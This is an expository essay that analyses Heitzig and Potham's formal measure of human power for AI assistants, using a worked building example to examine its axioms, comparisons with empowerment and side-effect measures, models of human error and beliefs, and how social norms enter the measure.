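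The logarithm comes from *composition additivity*. Suppose Ana's choice of room has nothing to do with her choice of drink, and each possible goal combines a room with a drink. Her power over both together should then be the sum of her power over each. Two rooms and two drinks make four combinations, and 1 bit plus 1 bit makes 2 bits. (Discounting spoils this slightly. If both choices take effect one step later, the combined goal carries one step of discounting, whereas multiplying the two separate capabilities discounts twice.)

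None of the axioms fixes how far above 1 the exponent ζ should be, and a value for ζ means little without the pragmatic choice to make C a probability. If one calculated C by the square-root method instead, every capability would be the square of a discounted probability, so an exponent of 2 would have the same effect as an exponent of 4 in Heitzig and Potham's version.

### How much certainty should count

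The table gives Ana's power in five situations, leaving out discounting and the hall where she starts. The axioms exclude ζ = 1, but it is useful for comparison. In the third row, each of two lifts stops at one of two rooms at random, so by choosing the right lift she can reach any one of the four rooms half the time.

| Ana's situation | Capability for each of the four rooms | Power at ζ = 1 | Power at ζ = 2 | Power at ζ = 3 |
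|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can reach any of the four rooms for sure | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| She can reach two for sure; the others stay locked | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| She chooses between two lifts | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 bit | 0 bits | −1 bit |
| She ends up in the same room whatever she does | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| She ends up in a random room whatever she does | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0 bits | −2 bits | −4 bits |

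With ζ = 2, four goals that she can each attain with probability 1/2 count as much as one certain goal, so her power is 0 bits. A negative value means that she can effectively attain less than one goal, so her power would be higher if one fixed outcome were certain, even one she had no part in choosing.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that Ana's power should be equally far from zero in the first row, where she decides everything, and in the last row, where chance does. They favour ζ = 2 because no other value achieves this. Her power is zero when the same thing happens whatever she does, since neither she nor chance then has any influence. Setting ζ = 2 also simplifies some of the mathematics. For instance, when Ana's choices make no difference, the sum is the probability that two separate evenings end in the same room.

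This appealing symmetry around zero fits badly with coverage because it depends on the hall belonging to no goal. If being in the hall is a goal too, Ana has already attained one goal for certain, so the sum is at least 1 and her power can never be negative. At ζ = 2, the last row then rises to about 0.3 bits and the first to about 2.3. The argument better suits an earlier version of the measure, which Heitzig and Potham (2025) call ICCEA power (for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous") in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. That version requires only that every complete course of events fulfil at least one goal, so negative values can occur.

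The exponent ζ determines how much the basement rooms count. Ana has time to try only one of the four unmarked doors there, so her capability for each room is ¼. With ζ = 2, the four rooms together add only 0.25 to her effective number of goals. Unlocking a fifth unmarked door would lower the rooms' total contribution to 0.20, because she would be less likely to find any particular room. If she reads signs, putting one on each of the four doors would raise the contribution to 4.

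A preference for certainty can also make Ana less likely to get what she wants. Suppose the software can give her two of four rooms for sure, or a 60% chance of whichever of the four she wants. With ζ = 2, the two sure rooms count as 2 and the four uncertain ones as 1.44, so the software would choose the sure ones. But if she is equally likely to want any of the four, she would then get the room she wants only 50% of the time instead of 60%. The two options count equally when ζ is about 1.36. People can plan around a room they are sure of reaching, which is a fair reason to value certainty, but it does little to determine how large ζ should be.

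Heitzig and Potham want power to be spread among people rather than concentrated. They combine everyone's power at a given moment as −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI), where I is each person's power and a larger ξ (xi) protects the least powerful more. With ξ = 1, if one person loses their last choice between two options, no gain to one other person who also had two options can make up for it. To judge the long term, they discount later moments, give extra weight to moments when people have little power, and penalise uncertainty.

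### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had earlier proposed a measure that doesn't use goals, in *Empowerment* (2005). They described it as a quantity that any creature could usefully increase, whatever its way of life. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach new places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Strategy in the board game Othello improved greatly once players paid attention to mobility, the number of moves open to them. But counting actions is not enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

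Their solution comes from the theory of communication. A sender transmits a signal, and a receiver gets it in a possibly altered form. The *mutual information* between the two is the number of bits that the received signal contains, on average, about the signal sent. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the signals could achieve. Klyubin and colleagues treat a sequence of n actions as the signal sent and the state of the creature's sensors n steps later as the signal received:

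empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing the actions, of the mutual information between the actions and the later sensor state

If Ana has four buttons and each lights a different lamp, her empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons light the same lamp, it is 0. It is also 0 if she cannot perceive the lamps, because only effects that reach the senses count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a person can make a particular neuron fire. If the person never perceives the result, even indirectly, it adds nothing to their empowerment. An effect does not have to be useful to count. A creature that lives in darkness but can produce a flash and see it has some empowerment from the flash.

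Heitzig and Potham compare their measure with a version of empowerment that uses the resulting states of the world instead of sensor readings. They take a case where a person acts once, each single outcome is a possible goal, and ζ = 1. The starting state is not part of any goal, as in the table. If the person always takes the action most likely to attain her goal, her power is at least as great as her empowerment.

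For example, a lift has two buttons, one for each of two rooms, but faulty wiring sends Ana to the wrong room three times in ten. Her capability for each room is 0.7, so her power is log₂(0.7 + 0.7), or about 0.49 bits. Her empowerment is only about 0.12 bits, because an observer who sees where she ends up learns little about which button she pressed.

The proof starts with the highest probability that any button gives each room. These probabilities add up to Z, which is 1.4 here, and log₂ Z is Ana's power. Dividing them by Z gives a reference distribution over the rooms. No button gives any room more than Z times its share in that distribution, so the results of pressing a button differ from the reference by at most log₂ Z bits on average. The capacity of a channel cannot exceed the largest such difference. For larger values of ζ, Heitzig and Potham prove a similar inequality for empowerment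 minus (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. They conjecture that something similar holds when people act over several steps.

Now suppose an engineer repairs the wiring, but Ana presses the wrong button three times in ten. She still reaches the room she wants 70% of the time, so her power is still 0.49 bits. Her empowerment, however, rises to one bit, so it is now greater than her power rather than less. It rises because each button now leads reliably to its own room, and capacity is calculated for the best possible use of the buttons, regardless of how Ana would actually use them.

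Clear labels on the buttons would help Ana and increase her power, but they would leave her empowerment at 1 bit, so an assistant built to increase empowerment would have no reason to add them. The way of choosing actions that achieves the maximum also isn't a plan for getting anywhere. In the repaired lift, it is to press the two buttons at random, half the time each.

### Other ways to measure options

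Economists reached a much simpler measure by asking how much freedom of choice a menu of options offers. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that counting the options, which they call a naive rule, is the only rule that satisfies three plausible axioms. The first axiom is that all menus with a single option offer equal freedom, since none offers a choice. The second is that two options offer more freedom than one. The third, an independence condition, is that adding the same new option to two menus never changes which offers more.

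Counting gives odd results when options are nearly alike. Suppose the building had a second workshop identical to the first. Under the rule, a menu with only the first workshop offers as much freedom as a menu with only the kitchen, and adding the second workshop to both must keep them equal. Two identical workshops therefore offer as much freedom as a workshop and a kitchen, which few people would accept. Other economists have tried to repair the rule by accounting for how varied the options are.

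When Ana can attain every goal on a list for sure, Heitzig and Potham's measure is the logarithm of the number of goals, so it ranks menus exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule does. It also has the same problem with near-duplicates, because its axioms treat all goals alike and ignore how they are related. It improves on the counting rule by giving partial credit for options a person might fail to reach.

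AI safety researchers developed related measures to limit the side effects of AI systems. Relative reachability, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, measures which states remain within reach. Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, measures how well an agent could still do on a range of reward functions. Heitzig and Potham describe C as a hybrid of the two, except that C measures what a person can attain, while both earlier methods measure what the AI system could still bring about. A robot with a master key loses no options when it locks the workshop, because it can reopen the door, but Ana may lose options she had for the evening.

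The same line of work led in 2020 to a criterion called *non-obstruction*, which does concern what people can do. An AI system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if a person would do no worse at attaining any of them with the system on than with it off. How well the person does depends on a human model. Nobody has to write that model down, because non-obstruction is a tool for thinking about AI systems, but software that acted on Heitzig and Potham's measure would need a working version.

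Non-obstruction also rules out trading one goal for another. Suppose a caretaker would leave only the reading room open without the software. Software that locked the reading room and opened the workshop and the kitchen would raise Ana's power from 0 bits to 1, but it would obstruct her whenever she came to read. If none of her capabilities falls, her power cannot fall either. Non-obstruction is therefore stricter than requiring that her power not fall, provided both requirements use the same starting point and the same goals.

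Non-obstruction protects people well but is hard to satisfy. Every AI system obstructs the goal that nobody ever switch one on, so the set of goals has to exclude such cases. The comparison with leaving the system off can also mislead, because a system that caused a disaster would count as non-obstructive if a similar disaster would have happened anyway. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse non-obstruction alongside a formal version of the requirement that a system follow a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing them. They prove that a system meeting this formal requirement preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

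### Which goals to count

How finely a designer divides the world into goals can change the result as much as anything in the building. If each of the three rooms off the hall is one goal, opening any two of them gives Ana 1 bit. If the designer instead lists the workshop's eight benches as separate goals but leaves the other rooms whole, opening the workshop and either other room gives her log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Opening the reading room and the kitchen still gives 1 bit, so the software will open the workshop every evening. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others and that some are much broader, which leaves room for both honest error and manipulation.

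Counting every possible set of outcomes as a goal produces strange numbers, though it might look more neutral. Three rooms form eight sets, including the empty one. If Ana ends up in the reading room whatever she does, she attains the four sets that contain it and has 2 bits of power. If she can choose any of the three rooms, she can attain all seven non-empty sets and has about 2.8 bits. Going from no choice to complete freedom therefore adds less than 1 bit. With one goal per room, the same change takes her from 0 bits to about 1.6.

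The 2025 version of the measure avoids this if the designer divides the possible courses of events into goals so that each course fulfils exactly one. Heitzig and Potham suggest this as a natural choice, but somebody still has to decide where one goal ends and the next begins. They hope designers could draw on the general knowledge of human goals in large language models. This would require statistical data about what people in general might want, but no data about any particular person.

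In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham offer a canonical set that needs no separate list: every state in the software's model of the world is a goal of its own. The simplest case is a world where only one path leads to each state, and where a person who wants a distant state pursues it one step at a time. Power then has a formula that refers only to the states that can come next:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × the sum, over next states s′, of p(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

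Here p(s′) is the probability that the person reaches s′ next if she tries to, and the 1 stands for the state she is already in. The software no longer has to go through the goals one by one, which saves a lot of computation. If several paths lead to a state, the formula still works, but each goal is then a particular sequence of states.

The canonical set moves the difficulty from the list of goals to the list of states. Leaving discounting aside, a hall that leads reliably to two rooms has an effective number of 3, one for itself and one for each room. If one room is a workshop and the model describes eight benches inside it as further states, the hall's number rises to 11. A designer could therefore favour the workshop by describing it in more detail. This might also happen unintentionally, since a model learned from data would probably be most detailed about the places that appeared most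 often in the data. Heitzig and Potham had themselves objected in 2025 to goals that each consist of a single final state, partly because such goals cause problems when somebody refines the model.

### Values and basic capabilities

Some critics doubt that a count of bare goals measures the right thing. Heitzig and Potham mention Lowe and colleagues, including Heitzig himself, who argued in 2025 that AI systems should attend to people's values instead of their preferences. They also mention Alex John London and Hoda Heidari, whose 2024 account of AI ethics is based on people's freedoms and requires a list of fundamental capabilities.

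Suppose Ana can leave the building through one exit and can also open any of ten empty cupboards. Most people would think the exit more important than all the cupboards together, and a list of fundamental capabilities could rank it first. But under Heitzig and Potham's axioms, being outside is one goal and each open cupboard is another, so the cupboards contribute ten goals and the exit only one, unless going outside makes other goals attainable.

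Heitzig and Potham answer that both alternatives require more of an AI system, which would need a deep understanding of what situations mean to people to promote their values or protect their fundamental freedoms. Compiling the list of capabilities is also difficult in itself. Their own measure relies mainly on which states exist, which actions are available and what those actions lead to.

This answer explains what a machine can work out, but it doesn't address the critics' point about what matters. Still, structure captures more of what matters than the cupboard example suggests. Going outside normally gives Ana access to the rest of the town, so if she cannot leave the building, she loses almost every goal beyond it. Health, freedom of movement and literacy would also score highly because they make many other goals attainable, and nobody would have to list them in advance. The measure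 does worst with things people value for their own sake. Relief from pain in the last hours of someone's life makes few further goals attainable, so a count of goals would give it very little weight.

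## Mistakes, habits and mistaken beliefs in the measure

The human model affects Ana's power only through how likely she is to take each action, given a goal, so haste, habit and false beliefs must enter the measure by changing those probabilities. The kind of mistake the designer assumes determines how far they lower her capability C and what would raise it again.

### Random mistakes

Boltzmann-rational choice can predict actions from a goal as well as help to infer rewards from actions. The formula is

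π(a|s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, g, a)) / the sum, over all available actions b, of exp(β × Q(s, g, b))

Q(s, g, a) is the value of action a to someone with goal g, defined here as the discounted probability that she attains g if she takes a now and then acts as she usually does.

Suppose Ana is in a lift with two buttons, one for each of two rooms. This example ignores discounting and the starting state. The button for the room she wants has a value of 1, and the other has a value of 0. She presses the correct button with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), which is also her capability for each room.

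| β | C for each room | Power at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1 bit |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.10 bits |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 bits |

As β grows without limit, her power approaches the 1 bit of someone who never errs.

When an observer infers rewards, β has no fixed meaning, because doubling β and halving every reward predicts the same behaviour. In this measure the values are probabilities, so β does have a fixed meaning. Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025 that if people typically err between 0.1% and 5% of the time, β should lie between about 3 and 7. This conversion assumes two options with values of 1 and 0. With one right button and nine wrong ones, β = 3 gives an error rate of 31%.

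The model also predicts more errors when the goal is far away, because Boltzmann choice depends on the difference between values and discounting shrinks that difference. If the room is 20 steps from the lift and the discount factor is 0.9, the right button is worth only 0.12. At β = 3, Ana then presses it just 59% of the time.

A simpler model gives the person a fixed error rate, ε, whatever is at stake. If Ana takes the wrong turn 10% of the time and has to make three correct turns in a row, her capability is 0.9³, or about 0.73, before discounting. Her error rate no longer rises with distance from her goal, but it also doesn't fall when a mistake matters more, so she is as likely to slip at a door that locks behind her as at one she can reopen. Heitzig and Potham use both models in the 2026 paper, depending on the situation they are analysing.

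Their 2025 supplement also considers a rule in which the probability of an action is proportional to its value raised to the power β. Halving every value then leaves the probabilities unchanged, which removes the problem with distance. But an action with a value of 0 is never chosen, so Ana would never press the wrong button in the lift. People do press wrong buttons, and some of them also prepare carefully for exams years away, so neither rule seems right in every case.

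If β is unknown, the software can assign probabilities to a range of values and average the results, but it should average the chance that the whole plan succeeds, rather than the chance of getting each turn right. Suppose Ana is alert on half of all evenings and never errs, and on the others she is so tired that she guesses and is right half the time. Her chance of getting two turns in a row right is 0.625, because she succeeds for certain on alert evenings and a quarter of the time on tired ones. Averaging each turn first gives 0.75 per turn and 0.75², or about 0.56, for two, which is too low. Mistakes that come in clusters reduce the chance of completing a long plan less than the same number of mistakes scattered at random.

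### Habit and deliberation

People do much of what they do without comparing options at all. Heitzig and Potham therefore mix two kinds of behaviour:

π = ν × (default policy) + (1 − ν) × (Boltzmann choice)

The weight ν (nu) is the probability that the person acts out of habit in a given state. The default policy specifies the habit, which can come from a social norm. A fixed error rate is a special case. For example, if Ana deliberates perfectly 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of two buttons at random, she errs 10% of the time.

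In the hall, the reading room is on the left and the workshop on the right. Ana has a habit of drifting left towards the noticeboard, and when the habit takes over she turns left nine times in ten. With ν = 0.3 and β = 3, her capabilities are:

- reading room: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.94
- workshop: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.70

Her power at ζ = 2 is 0.45 bits, compared with 0.86 without the habit. If her habit were to turn either way at random, both capabilities would be 0.82 and her power would be 0.42 bits. Her power is slightly higher with the lopsided habit because the measure favours reliability, although that habit harms her most at the workshop.

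A habit can also help, because the default policy can depend on the goal. Suppose a regular walks to the workshop out of habit 30% of the time and always succeeds, and deliberates the other 70% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.95. Her capability for reaching the workshop is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.97, slightly higher than the 0.95 she would have if she deliberated every time.

Both ν and β may vary from state to state. If Ana's β is 3 on a quiet evening and 1 when the closing bell is ringing, the two-button lift gives her 0.86 bits in the first case and 0.10 in the second. Letting her choose before the bell therefore adds about three quarters of a bit, even though it gives her no new options. Heitzig and Potham intend this, because it gives the AI system a reason to prefer situations in which people can think clearly.

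### What Ana expects of other people

A person decides using her own beliefs, so the model has to keep two values apart. Heitzig and Potham calculate an *expected value*, the chance of success as the person sees it, and an *effective value*, the chance as the AI system estimates it. The expected value determines what she does and uses her own beliefs about how others will act, many of which are shaped by norms. The effective value combines her resulting behaviour with the system's predictions about everyone else. Only the effective value counts towards her power.

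Suppose the workshop has an inner door that only the people inside can open. Ana can knock, or she can walk round to the street entrance, where she gets in 50% of the time. She thinks somebody will answer a knock only 20% of the time, but the software predicts 90%. At β = 3, and with no habit involved, she knocks on 29% of evenings.

- As she sees it, her chance of getting in is 0.29 × 0.2 + 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.41.
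- As the software sees it, her chance is 0.29 × 0.9 + 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.62.
- If she knew how willing people were to open the door, she would knock on 77% of evenings and her chance would be 0.81.

The false belief therefore lowers her C by 0.19, even though the door and the people behind it do not change. Reassurance that left her choices unchanged would not raise C, even if she felt much better about her prospects.

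An inaccurate belief can sometimes give a higher value than an accurate one. If Ana were certain that somebody would answer, she would knock on 82% of evenings and her effective value would be 0.83. Her overconfidence makes knocking, the better option, look even better, so she chooses it more often. This effect comes from how Boltzmann choice responds to differences in value, and it may not hold for real people.

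Economists often avoid the gap between the two values by assuming an equilibrium, in which everyone's beliefs about the others are correct. Heitzig and Potham deliberately don't assume this, although it would have simplified their model, because a system that assumed people already understood one another would assign no benefit to helping them do so.

### What Ana expects of the AI system

The same distinction applies to beliefs about the software itself. In this example, the software gives Ana a remote control with sixteen buttons that each do something different to the building. The sixteen results are the possible goals, again excluding the starting state. The table uses β = 3 and ζ = 2, and assumes that she must press one button and can see what it does.

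| What Ana knows about the buttons | C for each result | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button has the correct label | 0.57 | 2.4 bits | 4 bits |
| There are no labels and she has no idea | 0.06 | −4 bits | 4 bits |
| Every label is wrong and she trusts them | 0.03 | −6.3 bits | 4 bits |

Without labels, the remote control gives her less power by this measure than a single fixed outcome would. Wrong labels are worse than none, because they make her less likely to press the button she needs. Labels do not change her empowerment, as was also true in the lift.

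Getting results like these requires a human model with a rule for what people expect of an AI system. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham assume that the person always expects the worst action the system has not ruled out. The system can rule out actions by making a *commitment*. If the software has committed to opening the workshop when Ana presses the green button, it can no longer refuse after she presses it, so she can count on the door opening.

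They apply this to a robot that can do task A or task B for a person who wants one of them and has two buttons to press. If the robot has made no promise, the person fears that either button might lead to the wrong task, so both have an expected value of 0 and she picks one at random. At ζ = 2, the measure oddly ranks a robot that responds to her choice below one that ignores it if she can't tell what she is choosing. A robot that secretly plans to do A for one button and B for the other gives her −1 bit, while a robot that does A whatever she presses gives her 0 bits. A robot that tells her what each button does, and commits to it, gives her 0.86 bits at β = 3.

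Heitzig and Potham say that they assume the worst case because it gives the system an incentive to make commitments, "not for realism". An average over the possible actions would have worked equally well in the two-button example, because both buttons would still have looked the same. The two assumptions give different results when the person has an alternative that doesn't involve the system.

Suppose the workshop door is locked. Ana can ask the software to open it, or she can try the back stairs, which get her in 40% of the time. The software always opens the door when someone asks, but it has never promised to. At β = 3, her capability depends on what she expects:

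| What Ana expects if she asks | Chance that she asks | C for the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| The worst: the door stays shut | 23% | 0.54 |
| An even chance that it opens | 57% | 0.74 |
| An 80% chance, because it has opened before | 77% | 0.86 |
| Certainty, because the software has promised | 86% | 0.91 |

Under the worst-case assumption, a promise raises C by 0.38. For somebody who has watched the door open many times, it adds only about 0.05. The assumption therefore exaggerates how much people gain from promises and undervalues a reliable assistant that hasn't made one. Overvaluing promises is perhaps more acceptable than undervaluing them.

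The 2026 paper takes the human model as given. Heitzig and Potham allow it to describe how people adapt to what the system has done, because the system's past behaviour helped produce the present state. The model could then include the third row of the table. Their result about commitments requires only a perfectly rational person who gives some probability to every action the system has not ruled out. This is more realistic than the 2025 version, which stipulated what people expect, but somebody now has to find out what they expect.

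In both versions, Ana's behaviour can depend on the software's plans only through its past actions and its promises. Otherwise her choices and its plan would depend on each other, and several combinations might be consistent. This restriction lets the software first work out how people behave and then choose its own policy.

### When the equations have several solutions

A similar circular dependence can arise within one person. The value of an action depends on how Ana will behave later, and her later behaviour depends on the values of her actions. If she can return to the same state repeatedly, the Boltzmann equations may have more than one solution.

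Heitzig and Potham give an example in their 2025 supplement, retold here with a workbench. Ana has to renew her claim to the bench every day. Each time she does, she receives a reward of 1 and keeps the bench. If she forgets once, she loses it for good and receives nothing more. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bench she never lost would be worth 100.

Let p be the probability that she renews on any given day. Renewing is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99p) to her and forgetting is worth 0, so Boltzmann choice requires

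p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β / (1 − 0.99p)))

At β = 0.2, three values of p satisfy this equation: about 0.63, about 0.93 and almost exactly 1. They make the bench worth about 1.7, 12 and 100 respectively. In the pessimistic solution, Ana expects to forget before long, so she values the bench little and takes little care to renew it. In the optimistic one, she expects to keep it, so she values it highly and hardly ever forgets. Her expectation is self-fulfilling in all three solutions.

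Heitzig and Potham report three solutions for β between about 0.20 and 0.78. Solving the equation above gives the same three kinds of solution, but for a lower range, from about 0.07 to 0.29. The model is extremely sensitive to β at the top of that range. At β = 0.28 the pessimistic solution makes the bench worth about 2.8, but at β = 0.30 that solution no longer exists and the only one left makes the bench worth 100. Nobody could measure a person's β precisely enough to tell whether it was just below or just above the top of the range.

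These values of β are small only because the rewards add up to as much as 100. The same thing can happen to C, which never exceeds 1. Suppose Ana is building a boat. Each day she keeps at it, she has a 1% chance of finishing, and one lapse ends the project. Without discounting, this gives the same equation with β divided by 100. At β = 20, her capability to finish the boat could be 0.02, 0.12 or almost 1. Goals that take persistence are common and important, so this matters in practice.

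Heitzig and Potham had hoped to single out one solution by starting at β = 0, where there is only one, and following it as β rises. In their example, that solution disappears partway. They also considered gradually raising the discount factor instead, but were unsure whether this would have a similar problem.

The 2026 paper avoids the difficulty by assuming that no state recurs and that the world eventually ends. A designer can arrange this by including the date in every state and setting a last day. The software starts from that day and works backwards, so each value depends only on values it has already calculated, and there is exactly one solution. But the choice of a last day influences what that solution is. The modelled Ana takes little care on the final days because she has nothing left to look forward to. This makes the bench less valuable on the days before, and so on back to the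 start. At β = 0.2 and with a long enough calendar, the calculation settles on the pessimistic solution whether or not Ana is a pessimist.

### Options that are nearly the same

Boltzmann choice comes from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed for choices between distinct options. It makes odd predictions when some options are almost identical. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model predicts that half of all people will go left. If two more paths much like the right-hand one are added beside it, the model predicts that only a quarter will go left.

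Bobu and colleagues tested this online with 80 people and excluded three who failed an attention check. In the group that saw one good path on each side, 47.5% of the choices of a good path were for the left. In the other group, which saw three similar paths on the right, 41% chose left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would choose left, while the researchers' alternative, LESS, predicted 47.5%. Only the Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from what people did. However, the second group made only 37 choices, which is too few to show whether extra paths have a small effect or none.

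LESS divides each option's Boltzmann weight by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

probability of a path ∝ exp(reward of the path) / (its total similarity to all the paths, itself included)

Under LESS, three identical paths share the weight of one. LESS compares paths by the features that determine the reward, and a designer has to choose those features. Doors that look alike but lead to different rooms do not count as similar, so LESS would not explain why people confuse them.

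This could change C noticeably. At β = 3, Ana has a capability of 0.95 for the reading room when there is one wrong turn. Boltzmann choice lowers this to 0.87 if the wrong side of the hall has three neighbouring doorways into the same corridor, and raises it to 0.98 if the three doorways are on the correct side instead. LESS leaves it at about 0.95 in each case. A programmer who describes one turn as three slightly different movements changes the Boltzmann prediction in the same way, even if there is only one doorway. The way a designer divides Ana's behaviour into actions can therefore change her power, as we saw with the way a designer divides the world into goals.

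A related problem is that the measure depends on whether the model treats choices as separate or combined. If Ana chooses one of two rooms and, separately, one of two drinks, each choice gives her 0.86 bits at β = 3, for a total of 1.72 bits. If the model has her choose among the four combinations at once, she gets the one she wants only 87% of the time and has 1.60 bits. The additivity that Heitzig and Potham require of their measure holds only because they assume that the person makes the two choices independently.

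### Mistakes with a direction

In the Boltzmann model, the action with the highest value is always the most likely one, but in many real errors it is not. If Ana firmly believes that the workshop is on the left when it is on the right, then at β = 3 she goes the wrong way 95% of the time. Her capability for the workshop is 0.05, whereas a model in which her beliefs are correct would give 0.95. Making her more careful would lower her capability further, because she would follow her false belief more consistently.

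The basic model covers beliefs about other people and the AI system, but not mistaken beliefs about the floor plan. Two extensions in the 2025 supplement by Heitzig and Potham could help. One adds a bias to each action before the exponential, to represent an inclination or a feeling of social pressure. With β = 3 and a bias of 4 towards the left, Ana turns right for the workshop only 27% of the time.

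The other extension gives people memories of what they have observed, from which they form beliefs about the state of the world. This suits the floor plan better, because a sign can correct a belief but would not obviously remove a bias. However, the formulas average even the effective value over the states that the person's own memories make likely. If Ana starts out with a false idea of the building, her apparent capability will therefore depend on her beliefs about it as well as on the facts. A designer who wanted C to measure her real chances would have to base that average on the software's knowledge of the building instead.

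### Plans that do not reach far enough

Some choices are harder to work out than others, even when the rewards are the same. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) object that Boltzmann choice ignores this difference, because it makes the probability of an action depend on the action's true value and not on the effort of discovering that value. They describe someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes for the blue one when the path to the orange one is hard to find. An observer who ignored the difficulty might conclude that this person had changed their mind about the stars.

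In this model, the person runs a planning procedure that can stop at any moment and still suggest an action. The *inference budget* is the number of steps it runs before stopping. Someone with a budget of two looks two moves ahead and then makes a rough guess about what follows. The observer infers the person's budget and rewards together.

Jacob and colleagues tried this on simulated travellers in a maze with five exits, giving them budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Their method predicted the next move correctly 44% of the time, against 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always planned 20 moves ahead. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann model found no significant differences between the travellers. Because they generated the data with their own model, these results show that the method can find budgets where they exist, but don't show that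 people plan this way. They report that it matched or outperformed Boltzmann models on human data from a colour-naming game and chess.

For the measure of power, the more important difference is what would help. Suppose the hall has two staircases, each leading to a landing with two doors, so Ana can reach four rooms. She may slip at random, going wrong 29% of the time at each of the two choices. Or she may be unable to plan past the next choice, so she guesses at the stairs but recognises the right door once she is in front of it. If she guesses wrong at the stairs, she has no time to go back. Either way, her capability for each room is 0.5 and her power at ζ = 2 is 0 bits. Now suppose a sign removes all error where it hangs.

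| Ana's limit | No signs | Sign at the stairs | Signs on both landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| She slips at random | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| She cannot plan past the next choice | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Software that fitted the wrong model could measure her present power exactly and still put the signs where they did nothing for her.

People also act on plans they have only partly worked out, as the short-sighted planners in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model do. When such a plan leads to a dead end, the effect on C depends on whether the person can get out.

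Suppose Ana can reach the workshop in two steps by the main route, and a corridor that looks shorter turns out to be blocked. If she tries the corridor first, she arrives after six steps in total. With a discount factor of 0.9, her capability is then 0.53 instead of 0.81. If the corridor door locks behind her, her capability is 0.

Boltzmann choice handles this case badly because it assumes that Ana already senses how bad the corridor is. At β = 3, she enters it 30% of the time when she can get out again and only 8% of the time when she can't. Her capability is 0.73 with the harmless corridor and 0.74 with the trap, so the measure counts the lock as a slight improvement. Someone who did not know that the corridor was blocked would be just as likely to enter it either way, and the lock would do them great harm. An assistant meant to protect people from irreversible mistakes needs a model in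 which people can fail to foresee them.

*Resource-rational* models also treat the amount of planning as a choice. The person weighs the benefit of more thought against the time or effort it would take. Suppose Ana can either guess between two turns, with an even chance of being right, or study a map that shows her the way. If reading the map takes seven steps, discounting at 0.9 per step reduces its benefit to 0.48, which is less than the 0.5 she gets from guessing, so she guesses and her capability is 0.5. If a clearer map with the same information takes only one step to read, she reads it and her capability is 0.9. In a model that assumes she already knows whatever the map shows, redrawing the first map would have no benefit.

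Jacob and colleagues object that existing models of planning with limited resources are difficult to apply to real behaviour because they make strong assumptions about how people plan. This is a fair complaint, but their own method also requires someone to specify the planning procedure before it can infer how long the procedure ran. Resource-rational choice would raise a further difficulty for a count of goals, because how hard a person thinks depends on the stakes, while the measure values attaining any goal at exactly 1. Unless a designer added the stakes separately, the modelled Ana would study the map no more carefully on her way to a medical appointment than on her way to a cup of tea.

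## Social norms in the measure

The measure has no separate term for social norms, such as the one that keeps visitors out of the staff kitchen, so a designer has to build the norm into something else. It could go into what Ana expects of other people, her habits, what the staff do when they find her in the kitchen, or the set of possible goals. The norm lowers Ana's score by a different amount under each choice, and two of the choices imply that she would be better off if the software locked the kitchen.

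### One norm in four places

Suppose Ana wants tea and has time to try only one place. The kitchen always has tea, and the café across the street is open on half of all evenings. With no norm and β = 3, she would choose the kitchen 82% of the time, so her capability for getting tea would be 0.91, ignoring discounting. If the software locked the kitchen, she would have only the café and her capability would be 0.5.

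The norm may affect what she expects. Suppose she thinks the staff turn visitors away on three evenings in five, although they never do. She then expects to get tea 40% of the time at the kitchen and 50% at the café, so she tries the kitchen on only 43% of evenings.

The norm may also have become a habit, so that on 80% of evenings she heads for the café without considering the kitchen. On the other evenings she compares the two, knowing that the staff don't mind. Heitzig and Potham say that in their 2025 world model, only people's habits and their expectations of one another depend significantly on what things mean to people.

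If the staff enforce the norm by turning visitors away on three evenings in five, and Ana knows this, the software needs no extra mechanism because it already predicts what other people will do. Finally, the designer could write the norm into the goal by counting Ana's tea only if she got it without breaking the rule. The states would then have to record where the tea came from.

| Where the norm enters | C with the kitchen open | C with the kitchen locked | What would help Ana |
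|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.91 | 0.50 | Leave the kitchen open |
| Her expectations | 0.71 | 0.50 | Tell her that the staff don't mind |
| Her habits | 0.58 | 0.50 | Prompt her to think before she walks past |
| The staff's reactions | 0.46 | 0.50 | Persuade the staff to let visitors in |
| The goal | 0.41 | 0.50 | Keep the café open later |

In the last two rows the café is the better choice, but a Boltzmann-rational Ana still sometimes tries the kitchen and goes without tea. Locking the door prevents that mistake, though in the other rows it removes her best chance of getting tea.

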